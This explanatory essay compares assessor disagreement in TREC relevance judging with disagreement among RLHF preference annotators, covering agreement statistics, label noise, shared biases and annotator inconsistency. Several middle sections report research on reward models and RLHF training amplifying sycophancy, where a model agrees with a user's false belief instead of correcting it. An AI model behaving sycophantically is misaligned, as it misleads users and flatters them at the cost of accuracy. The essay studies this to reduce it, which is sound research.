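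One reason to expect disagreement to affect systems fairly evenly is that most topics have a core of relevant documents that assessors agree on. Systems tend to rank these above the marginal ones, and average precision and nDCG give the most weight to the top of the list. Lesk and Salton found that their judges disagreed mainly about lower-ranked documents. The top-ranked documents usually resembled the query closely and were easier to judge.

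But disagreements aren't spread evenly. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found a strong correlation between a document's rank across systems and the chance that a second assessor would disagree about it. When simulated assessors followed this pattern, system rankings were less stable than when every document had the same chance of a changed judgment. This may be partly due to how the simulation combined ranks, which could favour systems that resemble one another. Still, a simulation that assigns errors at random probably makes a test collection look more reliable than it is.

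The third premise is that only the order of systems matters. According to Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a test collection exists to compare systems, and changes in judgment matter only if they change the comparison. A system's score has no fixed meaning because it changes with the assessor. In Parry and colleagues' experiment, for example, the new judgments generally lowered nDCG. A researcher can therefore use a collection to tell which of two systems is better, but can't use the score to tell how good either one is or compare it with a score from another collection.

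Harter objected to this narrow aim and wanted evaluation to reflect real users and the differences between them. The re-judging studies don't resolve that objection, because a ranking can stay the same with every set of judges and still be a poor guide to what an individual searcher needs, especially since Burgin found that results for individual queries did change.

### When the order changes

When a comparison uses few queries or the scores are close, changing the assessor can easily reverse the result. In 1996 Wallis and Thom compared two search techniques on seven queries, and which technique came out ahead depended on which set of judgments they used. The scores were close with every set, so the techniques may have been about equally good.

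Changing what counts as relevant can affect system rankings more than changing the assessor. For a later TREC, Voorhees asked assessors to separate highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones. Some systems were better at finding highly relevant pages and others at finding merely relevant ones, so the ranking depended on which pages counted. The three assessors also agreed on the best page for a topic only 34 percent of the time. An evaluator who cares mostly about the best answer therefore has less reason to rely on the earlier stability results.

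Less expert assessors can also change the outcome. In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three groups. "Gold" judges were experts in the task and had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written them. Agreement between the groups was low, and both scores and rankings shifted by small but consistent amounts. Because the shifts were consistent rather than random, averaging over more topics would not remove them. Voorhees's TREC-4 result came from trained NIST assessors, so it doesn't show that untrained workers could replace them without affecting the ranking.

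The direction of an assessor's mistakes matters too. In a 2010 simulation, Carterette and Soboroff found that conservative assessors, who accept few documents, left system rankings stable, while liberal assessors disrupted them. A likely reason is that most documents in a pool are irrelevant. In the TREC-4 example, the author accepted 82 documents and rejected 918. An assessor who wrongly rejects 5 percent of the relevant documents loses about 4 of them. One who wrongly accepts 5 percent of the irrelevant documents adds about 46, so more than a third of the documents counted as relevant would be mistakes, and systems would earn credit for finding them.

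The second premise is weakest when people's opinions have shaped the systems. TREC's legal track included searches in which people did much of the work, sometimes by labelling examples to train a classifier. Correcting assessors' errors there changed the systems' relative scores greatly, and *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* warns that the winner can depend on whether the assessor agrees with the people who built the system. Changing the assessor then doesn't affect all systems in roughly the same way, because systems whose builders shared the first assessor's view lose an advantage.

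## Whether disagreement is as harmless in preference training

Disagreement between assessors does little harm to rankings of search systems, for three reasons. Evaluators average over many topics, changing the assessor seldom helps the same system every time, and researchers usually care only about the order of systems. Preference annotators also disagree often, but all three reasons are weaker when developers use their labels to train a policy.

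### How often preference annotators agree

OpenAI published some of the earliest figures on agreement. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four texts. They matched the researchers' choice 38 percent of the time when the aim was a particular sentiment and 46 percent of the time for summaries, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators chose between two summaries and agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Researchers agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time on the hardest pairs, about 80 percent on the easiest, and about 95 percent when they had discussed the pair.

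*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement at Anthropic, about 63 percent. But this was agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic's researchers, and the company had largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

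These percentages look much better than the overlap of about a third between TREC assessors, but the two measures can't be compared. Overlap leaves out every document that both assessors reject, which is most of the pool. Annotators who compare two responses have no easy rejections to leave out, and they agree half the time even if they guess. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is a fairer comparison. In the TREC-4 example, an overlap of 0.32 went with a kappa of 0.44. If InstructGPT's annotators chose the first and second response equally often, their kappa was

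(0.73 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

So they agreed about as well as the TREC assessors did. Anthropic's 63 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.26. These figures also depend on which responses are compared, because a developer can raise agreement by pairing strong responses with weak ones.

Later projects have reported similar percentages. *HREF* (2024) found 67 percent agreement on average, ranging from about 60 to 74 percent across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), annotators agreed on 70 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 86 percent of harmlessness comparisons.

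Some recent datasets seem to show far better agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, labelled by more than 6,400 people. This is a weighted kappa, which penalises opposite strong preferences much more than opposite slight ones, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. It also describes the labels that remained after the team had removed much of the disagreement. The effect of such filtering is clear from the team's earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset and from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who analysed the individual labels behind two datasets:

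| Dataset | Weighted kappa before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.268 | – |
| HelpSteer2, ratings converted to preferences | 0.389 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 0.489 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | – | 0.890 |

Suppose five annotators rate a HelpSteer pair −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. The team keeps only the three closest labels, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the first response, although two of the five annotators preferred the second. The high kappa measures consistency only among the labels that remain, so it doesn't show that the annotators agreed.

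Forcing people to choose one response can also make them seem to disagree more than they do. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. The researchers relate this to Malaysia's different cultural and historical perspectives. For example, 1957 and 1963 are both defensible answers to when the country became independent. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would still give about 80 percent of prompts two or more majority-accepted responses. The result is good evidence that many prompts have several acceptable answers, but much weaker evidence that cultural perspectives explain why.

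### Random mistakes

Suppose 70 percent of people would prefer response A to response B if they judged carefully, but annotators record the wrong choice 20 percent of the time, at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer response A to response B, but 20 percent of the labels are flipped at random. A still wins, with about 62 percent of the labels. Random mistakes move every preference towards 50 percent, but they can't reverse one unless annotators are wrong more than half the time. They do make each label less informative, so a developer would need about three times as many to be equally sure that A is better. The gap between the two responses' Bradley-Terry scores also shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49.

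*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a more general version of this result. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their average value to annotators if the variation in people's judgments is independent and follows the same pattern for every response.

Averaging out labeling mistakes works less directly in preference training than in search, because a reward model has to score individual responses and is usually trained on only one label per pair. Mistakes can average out only across similar pairs, such as thousands of pairs in which one response contains an arithmetic error. Unusual kinds of prompts have few similar pairs, so a few wrong labels have little to offset them.

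Some evidence suggests that reward models tolerate noisy labels well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that dropping labels annotators were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, so those labels were still useful, though less so than confident ones. Removing the annotators who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. These annotators had already passed a training stage, so the result may not apply to an unscreened crowd.

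### Mistakes that annotators share

Now suppose that only 40 percent of people would prefer A on careful reflection, but A has some feature that attracts annotators, such as greater length or agreement with the user. If the feature adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing A, the calculation is

log-odds of 0.40 = −0.41  
−0.41 + 0.8 = 0.39, which is a probability of about 0.60

A bias of this size makes the response with the attractive feature win every pair in which between 31 and 50 percent of people would really have preferred it, even though it is the worse response.

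Extra labels make the problem worse. The majority picks the wrong response about 64 percent of the time with three annotators and about 98 percent of the time with 101. Agreement rates do not reveal the bias, because two annotators would agree on this pair 52 percent of the time with or without it. On a pair where people are evenly split, the same bias would raise agreement from 50 to 57 percent, so the data would appear to have improved.

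*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions, such as long periods of labelling distressing material, could shift what annotators reward, so a bias may not be a permanent trait. Effects that differ randomly from person to person would average out, but a lasting shift in one direction would not, even if the annotators worked independently. The paper proposes a way to test this hypothesis but has no data on whether the shift occurs.

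Shared biases can mislead search evaluators too, as the consistent differences between expert and non-expert assessors showed. But search results are already fixed when assessors judge them, so a shared bias affects the comparison only to the extent that the systems differ in the feature assessors favour. Policy training shifts the responses towards that feature.

### How training amplifies a shared bias

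A researcher who ranks search systems can ignore how far apart their scores are, but policy training depends on the size of the gaps. Under the usual objective, which rewards high scores and penalises moving away from the original model, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

its probability under the original model × e^(β × score)

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose the original model produces A and B equally often. With the biased labels from the last example, A's score is 0.39 higher than B's, so the trained policy produces A 60 percent of the time when β is 1 and about 88 percent when β is 5. Without the bias, A's score would be 0.41 lower than B's, and the policy would produce A about 12 percent of the time when β is 5.

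*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study whether a model corrects a user's false belief or sycophantically agrees with it. The paper shows that training makes sycophancy more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. When training is weak, this simplifies to a comparison of the two average scores. Strong training gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections. If the original model almost always corrects a mistake, training changes little because there are few agreeing responses to reinforce.

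They then trace the difference in scores back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can directly raise one group's scores relative to the other's. The difference depends on the average log-odds of choosing agreement in those comparisons, not on how often agreement wins. If annotators slightly favour agreement in most pairs but overwhelmingly reject it in a few, those few pairs can outweigh the rest.

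Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding pressure from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The responses that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

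The researchers next had a model produce several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

This is strong evidence that optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward model. The evidence that the bias comes from annotators is less direct, because the experiment started with finished reward models. It rests on the mathematics and on earlier work by Sharma and others, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

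The bias may come partly from having the person who wrote the request also judge the results, as TREC prefers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes preference labels more sycophantic, since people who write a prompt containing a mistake may choose the response that shares it. Anthropic's 2022 workers wrote their own messages and judged the replies. Separate annotators would be less likely to share the writer's mistake, but they would also know less about what the writer needed. Shapira and colleagues did not test their conjecture, so a developer should probably use separate annotators mainly for prompts whose answers can be checked.

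### When people want different things

Annotators can also disagree because they want different responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose the information costs 80 percent of users 1 point of satisfaction each and brings the other 20 percent a benefit worth 20 points. The average effect is

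0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2

Yet four out of five users chose the response that doesn't mention the grant, so the reward model gives the response that mentions it a lower score. It would learn the same thing whether the minority gained 2 points or 2,000, because each label records only which response a user chose.

With more than two responses, the single score is related to a voting method called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model orders responses by their average chance of winning against the others. The result can be surprising. Suppose annotators fall into two groups with these rankings:

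| | 60 percent of annotators | 40 percent of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Middle | B | C |
| Worst | C | A |

Response A beats both B and C in 60 percent of comparisons. B beats A in only 40 percent but beats C every time, so it averages 70 percent and gets the highest score. The reward model ranks them B, A, C, which matches no annotator's ranking. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. A single score can therefore depend on which other responses were compared, and more labels from the same groups won't recover what either group wants.

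Different written instructions can make annotators disagree, just as different personal tastes can. Most of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons asked for the more helpful response, while the rest asked which response was more harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of comparison and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52 percent of prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness. The combined model did so on 25 percent because its training data did not show which instruction each label was based on.

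Real annotators often disagree about matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues found conflicting preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, after leaving out cases in which everyone had at most a slight preference. They looked for reasons in a sample of these pairs, and some pairs had more than one:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
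| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Either could be what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. That is plausible for length and formatting, but the researchers had to infer annotators' reasons from the responses, and they agreed only moderately with each other on them (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59).

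### More labels and weighted votes

The simplest remedy for random mistakes is to ask several people about each pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. This may understate the benefit, because researchers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time on one set of pairs. If they were all equally reliable at picking the better summary, that rate implies each was right about 84 percent of the time, so even perfect labels would match a researcher on only 84 percent of pairs. The team still usually collected one label per pair, because collecting three would have covered only a third as many pairs for the same effort.

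A developer can compromise by having several annotators label only some of the pairs. On that project, 10 to 20 percent of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement without paying for several labels on every pair.

A majority vote wastes information when annotators differ in reliability, because it counts them all equally. A method Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 estimates each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each annotator gives each answer when the provisional answer is yes and when it is no. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who appear more accurate, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time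 can then outvote two who are right 60 percent of the time.

Dawid-Skene has a mixed record in search. *Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) compared crowd workers' judgments with those of NIST assessors on two TREC collections. Replacing majority voting with Dawid-Skene raised agreement with NIST from 65 to 70 percent on the 2009 collection, but only from 80 to 81 percent on the 2014 collection. Kutlu and colleagues point out that the 2009 workers varied more in reliability, so there was more to gain by weighting their judgments.

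On the 2009 collection, the improvement came from documents that NIST had judged irrelevant. Majority voting labeled more than half of these relevant, while Dawid-Skene labeled 37 percent relevant. However, Dawid-Skene also missed a few more of the documents that NIST had judged relevant. It therefore only partly corrected the crowd's tendency to label too many documents relevant. The method can correct only the bias that its estimates capture, so if nearly all workers make the same mistake, it will output that mistake as the correct answer.

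Dawid-Skene is harder to apply to preference data, partly because it needs annotators who judge many of the same items. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports using about 1,000 annotators, who rarely worked on common sets of samples. The method also assumes that each item has one right answer. If 80 percent of annotators like short responses and 20 percent like detailed ones, it will tend to classify the minority as unreliable and reduce their influence further. It therefore works best for checkable questions, such as which response contains a factual error, and for projects with a small, stable group of annotators. The gain may be small if the developer has already screened the annotators, since dropping the less reliable annotators of summaries didn't help.

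### Clearer criteria

Asking about each quality separately can increase agreement, because workers don't have to trade one quality against another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave one overall preference agreed 62 percent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety. The separate labels also passed researchers' checks more often. The developer still has to decide how to combine the two qualities, but can do so openly instead of leaving each worker to find a balance.

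Reviewing labels has a larger effect on agreement. In *HelpSteer2*, at least two people reviewed each annotation, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of this increase presumably came from correcting mistakes. Reviewers may also have replaced reasonable differences of opinion with their own view, which would also raise kappa.

Instructions carry the same risk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that when labelers follow a company's instructions, the model trained on their labels is partly aligned with the preferences of the researchers who wrote those instructions. A developer may want this for questions of safety. The search evidence also suggests that detailed instructions may help only modestly, since they didn't reduce assessors' errors in the experiment by Webber and colleagues.

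Still, clear criteria are the only one of these remedies that might prevent a shared bias, for example by having annotators check whether the user is mistaken before they compare tone. If the bias remains, a developer can correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty requires reliably detecting both the false belief and the agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers didn't test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

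### Keeping the votes

A developer who thinks disagreement is informative can keep every vote and train the reward model to predict how divided people will be. An ordinary reward model can't predict this, even if it learns from all the votes. Whether everyone finds two responses equally good or half strongly prefer one and half the other, the best Bradley-Terry prediction is 50 percent, and the two responses get equal scores.

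Zhang and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give each response an average score and a variance, which should be high when people disagree about the response. They tested how well it could identify the pairs that divided annotators, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted individual preferences about as accurately as the best ordinary models. A version that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models can flag some divided pairs for closer inspection, but they are not accurate enough to be the only basis for deciding which disagreements to respect.

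Predicted disagreement can also be used to make a policy more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a similar model on Anthropic's mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, then scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range instead of by its average. This penalises responses that look excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. The harmful answer scored higher on 13 percent of trick prompts, down from 25 percent with the ordinary combined model, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 2 percentage points. This approach would suit poetry less well, because it would favour inoffensive responses over ones that some people love.

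The case for keeping disagreement in the dataset is strongest when people have good reasons to want different responses. A developer who knows that a prompt divides annotators can train the policy to ask what the user meant, offer more than one answer, or adapt to the person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests giving more weight to annotators from a minority group when a response would particularly affect that group. Developers can't do any of this if the dataset records only the winning response.

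But many disagreements come from mistakes, and a model that reproduces the full range of opinion will also reproduce misconceptions. When annotators split three to one on an arithmetic question, the split doesn't justify giving the minority answer a quarter of the reward. Annotators are also a poor sample of users. InstructGPT had about 40, mostly from the United States and Southeast Asia, so even an accurate record of their disagreements wouldn't show how the public divides.

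*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn to predict. This distinction is useful but doesn't settle which differences to keep, because a shared misconception is also systematic. The decision has to depend on the prompt. Developers have good reason to reduce disagreement about facts, calculations and explicit instructions, and to preserve it for style and ambiguous requests. In both cases they should store the individual votes, with a code for each annotator, because they can calculate a majority later but can't recover votes they have discarded.

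Even a complete set of votes can't show whether someone who chose the less popular response has different taste or chose carelessly. One way to find out is to show the same person the same pair again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses annotators' inconsistency in a related way, as a sign that a label may not reflect a real preference.

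## Inconsistency within one assessor

A change in one person's label for the same item is harder to explain by taste than a disagreement between two people, although the person may have learned something between the two judgments. Measuring such changes requires repeated items. TREC's assessors often judged nearly identical documents, though TREC had not planned any repeats.

### Near-duplicates in TREC judgments

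News agencies resend stories with small updates, and some websites copy others page for page. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011) used these copies as a hidden test of consistency. They searched eight years of TREC judgments for pairs of documents that used almost the same words and had both been judged for the same topic. They read 58 of the documents this method found in one web collection, and only 2 were not duplicates.

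They counted only pairs in which the assessor had called at least one document relevant:

| Collection | Pairs | Inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 to TREC-3 (news) | 809 | 15% |
| TREC-6 (news) | 273 | 16% |
| TREC-7 and TREC-8 (news) | 379 | 19% |
| wt10g (web) | 1,706 | 17% |
| GOV2 (US government websites) | 12,484 | 19% |

These figures treat every judgment as relevant or not relevant. Assessors used three grades for the web collections, and when all three are counted separately, inconsistency rises to 19 percent for wt10g and 24 percent for GOV2. Most of these inconsistent pairs (82 and 72 percent, respectively) had one copy graded partially relevant and the other not relevant.

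The table also allows a rough comparison between assessors' consistency with themselves and their agreement with other people. We can measure self-overlap by dividing the number of pairs in which the assessor accepted both copies by the number in which the assessor accepted at least one. For TREC-6 it is 228 ÷ 273, or 0.84, while the overlap between NIST's assessors and the Waterloo team on that collection was only 0.33. Duplicates may not be typical documents, but the gap is so large that most disagreement between assessors probably comes from different views of relevance rather than from erratic judging.

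Inconsistency varied widely by topic. In each web collection, about a quarter of the topics with enough duplicates had more inconsistency than chance would explain, and on those topics assessors contradicted themselves on 36 to 79 percent of pairs. Longer topic statements didn't clearly reduce inconsistency. The statements for the first 100 TREC topics averaged 60 words, two or three times the length of later ones, and the inconsistency rate was still 13 percent.

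### Drift over a long list

TREC's files preserve the judging order, so Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson could measure how far apart an assessor saw two copies of the same document. In wt10g, an average of 457 documents separated copies judged inconsistently, compared with 207 for copies judged consistently. The gap was also significant in GOV2 (213 against 131) and TREC-6 (133 against 32), but not in the other news collections. Random slips would be equally likely at any distance, so assessors seem to forget their criteria or gradually change them.

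*Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010), an earlier paper by the same researchers, separated small changes of grade from large ones. In wt10g, pairs that changed between not relevant and partially relevant were 510 documents apart on average, while those that changed between not relevant and highly relevant were only 221 apart, close to the figure for consistent pairs. This would fit drift on borderline documents and simple mistakes on obvious ones, but wt10g had only about 22 of the large changes, and GOV2 didn't show the same contrast.

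Assessors were more likely to judge the second copy of a document the same way as the first if they had recently seen a similar document, perhaps because it reminded them of their earlier decision. The Waterloo team's assessors, who found documents by running their own searches, judged only 8 percent of duplicate pairs inconsistently on TREC-6, half NIST's rate. Search results tend to put similar documents together, which may have kept the criteria fresh in assessors' minds or just made the earlier answer easier to repeat.

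To see whether drift affects comparisons of systems, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson divided each topic's relevant documents into those judged early and those judged late, then ranked the systems using each half. For GOV2, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.61, while 1,000 random divisions gave values from 0.76 to 0.95. For TREC-8 it was 0.40, and only three systems were in the top ten of both rankings. Drift can't be the only cause of the TREC-8 result. NIST's judging order grouped the news stories by source, so the early and late halves also contained different kinds of documents.

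### Anchoring and threshold priming

An assessor's last decision also affects the next one. In GOV2, assessors accepted 20 percent of documents overall but 42 percent of those that came straight after a relevant one. Neighbouring documents often resemble each other, which could explain the difference, but the duplicates point to a real effect. Assessors rejected the first copy but accepted the second in 3 percent of pairs overall, and in 8 percent when they had just accepted another document.

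Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, used 400 Bing queries and 220 assessors to test whether grading one document affects the grade given to the next. One group graded only a target document for each query. Two other groups first graded a different document, the anchor, for the same query. Compared with assessors who saw no anchor, those who had graded the anchor Good or Perfect were more likely to give the target that same grade, while those who had graded it Bad were less likely to grade the target Bad.

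A longer run of documents seems to push grades the other way. In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration* (Scholer, Kelly and colleagues, 2013), assessors who started with many highly relevant documents gave lower grades later, and those who started with poor documents gave higher ones. In this effect, called threshold priming, the early documents set the standard for the rest. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports a similar effect in language models that grade documents.

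Shokouhi and colleagues suggest that both results can be right, because seeing many documents changes an assessor's general standard, while seeing one only creates an expectation about the next. Their result for Bad anchors doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since a single poor document raised the next grade.

Relevance judgments can depend heavily on the surrounding documents. In *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack showed people the same documents in different sets. People judged 54 percent of these documents relevant when the rest of the set was random or hard to classify, but only 42 percent when software had picked the rest as likely to be relevant.

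A changing threshold should affect pairwise choices less than ratings. Suppose an annotator would normally rate two responses 4 and 3. If a run of excellent responses makes the annotator stricter and lowers both ratings by 1, the first response still wins. The stricter threshold would affect ratings, thumbs-up votes and the decision to call both responses invalid. A change in what the annotator values would also affect pairwise choices, for example if several answers with errors led the annotator to value accuracy more and friendliness less. None of these search experiments used pairwise choices, so this argument still needs a test.

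### Preference annotators who label a pair twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few preference studies to measure consistency directly. Participants compared two responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

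This agreement rate is low, given that people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially. It is no higher than the agreement between different annotators in several of the projects described earlier. But the sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be from 57 to 79 percent. The scale also had an "about the same" option, so some people may have switched from a slight preference to a tie rather than to the other response.

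If every change were a reversal, a simple model would show what 68 percent means for a single label. Suppose an annotator picks the response they usually prefer with probability q, independently each time. Two labels then match with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.68 when q is 0.8. One label in five would therefore go against the annotator's usual preference.

The team decided to use only "much better" pairs to train and test its reward model. That left 291 pairs out of 673 with a clear winner, a large loss of data for labels that were still only 74 percent consistent.

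### Choices that annotators don't recognise

Annotators may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to choose the better response in 20 pairs each. After some choices, the website showed the chosen response again and asked for a reason. Four times per worker, it showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Workers failed to point out the swap in 91 percent of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed one out.

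One worker had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The website then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

This result doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. A swap counted as detected only if the worker's written reason explicitly mentioned it, so people who suspected a technical fault and carried on counted as not noticing. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen. Still, a written reason is weak evidence that a label is right, and a confirmation screen may not catch a misclick or a software error.

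Wu then measured how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved at about 16 percent wrong labels for a small model and about 33 percent for a larger one. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the small model's accuracy on other pairs fell by less than one percentage point, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

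Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more harm than reversing those on the 30 percent with the largest. This is worrying because annotators seem least consistent on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the group, while an inconsistent annotator would reverse only some, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary inconsistency.

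### Fatigue, learning and the rater-state hypothesis

The best evidence on long labelling projects comes from tasks other than relevance assessment. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students (a form of kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

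Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Drift could explain the lower agreement, but so could the tests and deadlines the students had during later batches, which produced most of the widely spaced labels. Labelling speed did not predict agreement, so a rule against fast work would not have solved the problem.

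People can also change their labels because they have improved. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence before and after a long annotation task. Each person's two sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.44, where 1 is perfect), though more than different people's labels agreed with each other (about 0.32). It notes that perfect consistency would have left no room for improvement. A low repeat score therefore shows that labels changed, but we need an outside standard to tell whether they got worse.

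A more specific version of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's untested stress hypothesis is that annotators under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings at once and delay practical advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the preference task or from content moderation that the same workers do at other times.

In their hypothetical example, 20 percent of labels come from strained annotators, and strain raises the chance of choosing a validating response by 15 percentage points. This moves the overall preference by 3 points, which is a score difference of 0.12 for two evenly matched responses.

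Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. The paper's most direct prediction is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to distressing material, but testing this requires records that only companies hold. The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 prompts to see whether software can reliably measure the predicted style. The paper acknowledges that the pilot can't show that human stress caused anything, because the preference ratings for Tulu 3 came from GPT-4o rather than people.

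### Corrections and their costs

Hidden repeats are the most direct check on consistency, and a few add little work. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of people's views on what a robot should do, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios and gives more weight to people who answer consistently. Twenty repeats give only a rough measure of one person's consistency, since someone who is consistent 80 percent of the time could easily score anywhere from 62 to 98 percent. About 35 repeats each are enough to tell that person from someone who guesses, but telling 80 percent from 70 percent takes nearly 300 each. Most projects should therefore use repeats to measure average consistency and find careless annotators, not to rank the rest.

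A repeated pair should reappear after a delay, with the two responses in reversed positions. Without the reversal, an annotator who always picks the left-hand response gets a perfect consistency score. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did both in a study of response similarity.

Known-answer items, which crowdsourcing projects commonly use, test annotators against an answer that an expert has already settled. They can expose a mistake that an annotator makes consistently, which repeating an item can't. They take expert time to prepare, but many annotators can take the same items. They work best for catching factual errors and checking whether annotators follow explicit instructions, because on a matter of taste a careful annotator may disagree with the expert.

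*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares the two checks mathematically and finds that repeats identify careless annotators better in a wide range of conditions, especially when people are almost evenly split. The analysis assumes that honest changes of mind happen but are rare. The 68 percent repeat rate suggests that they may be common on close pairs, so a developer should first measure how consistent careful annotators are on similar material.

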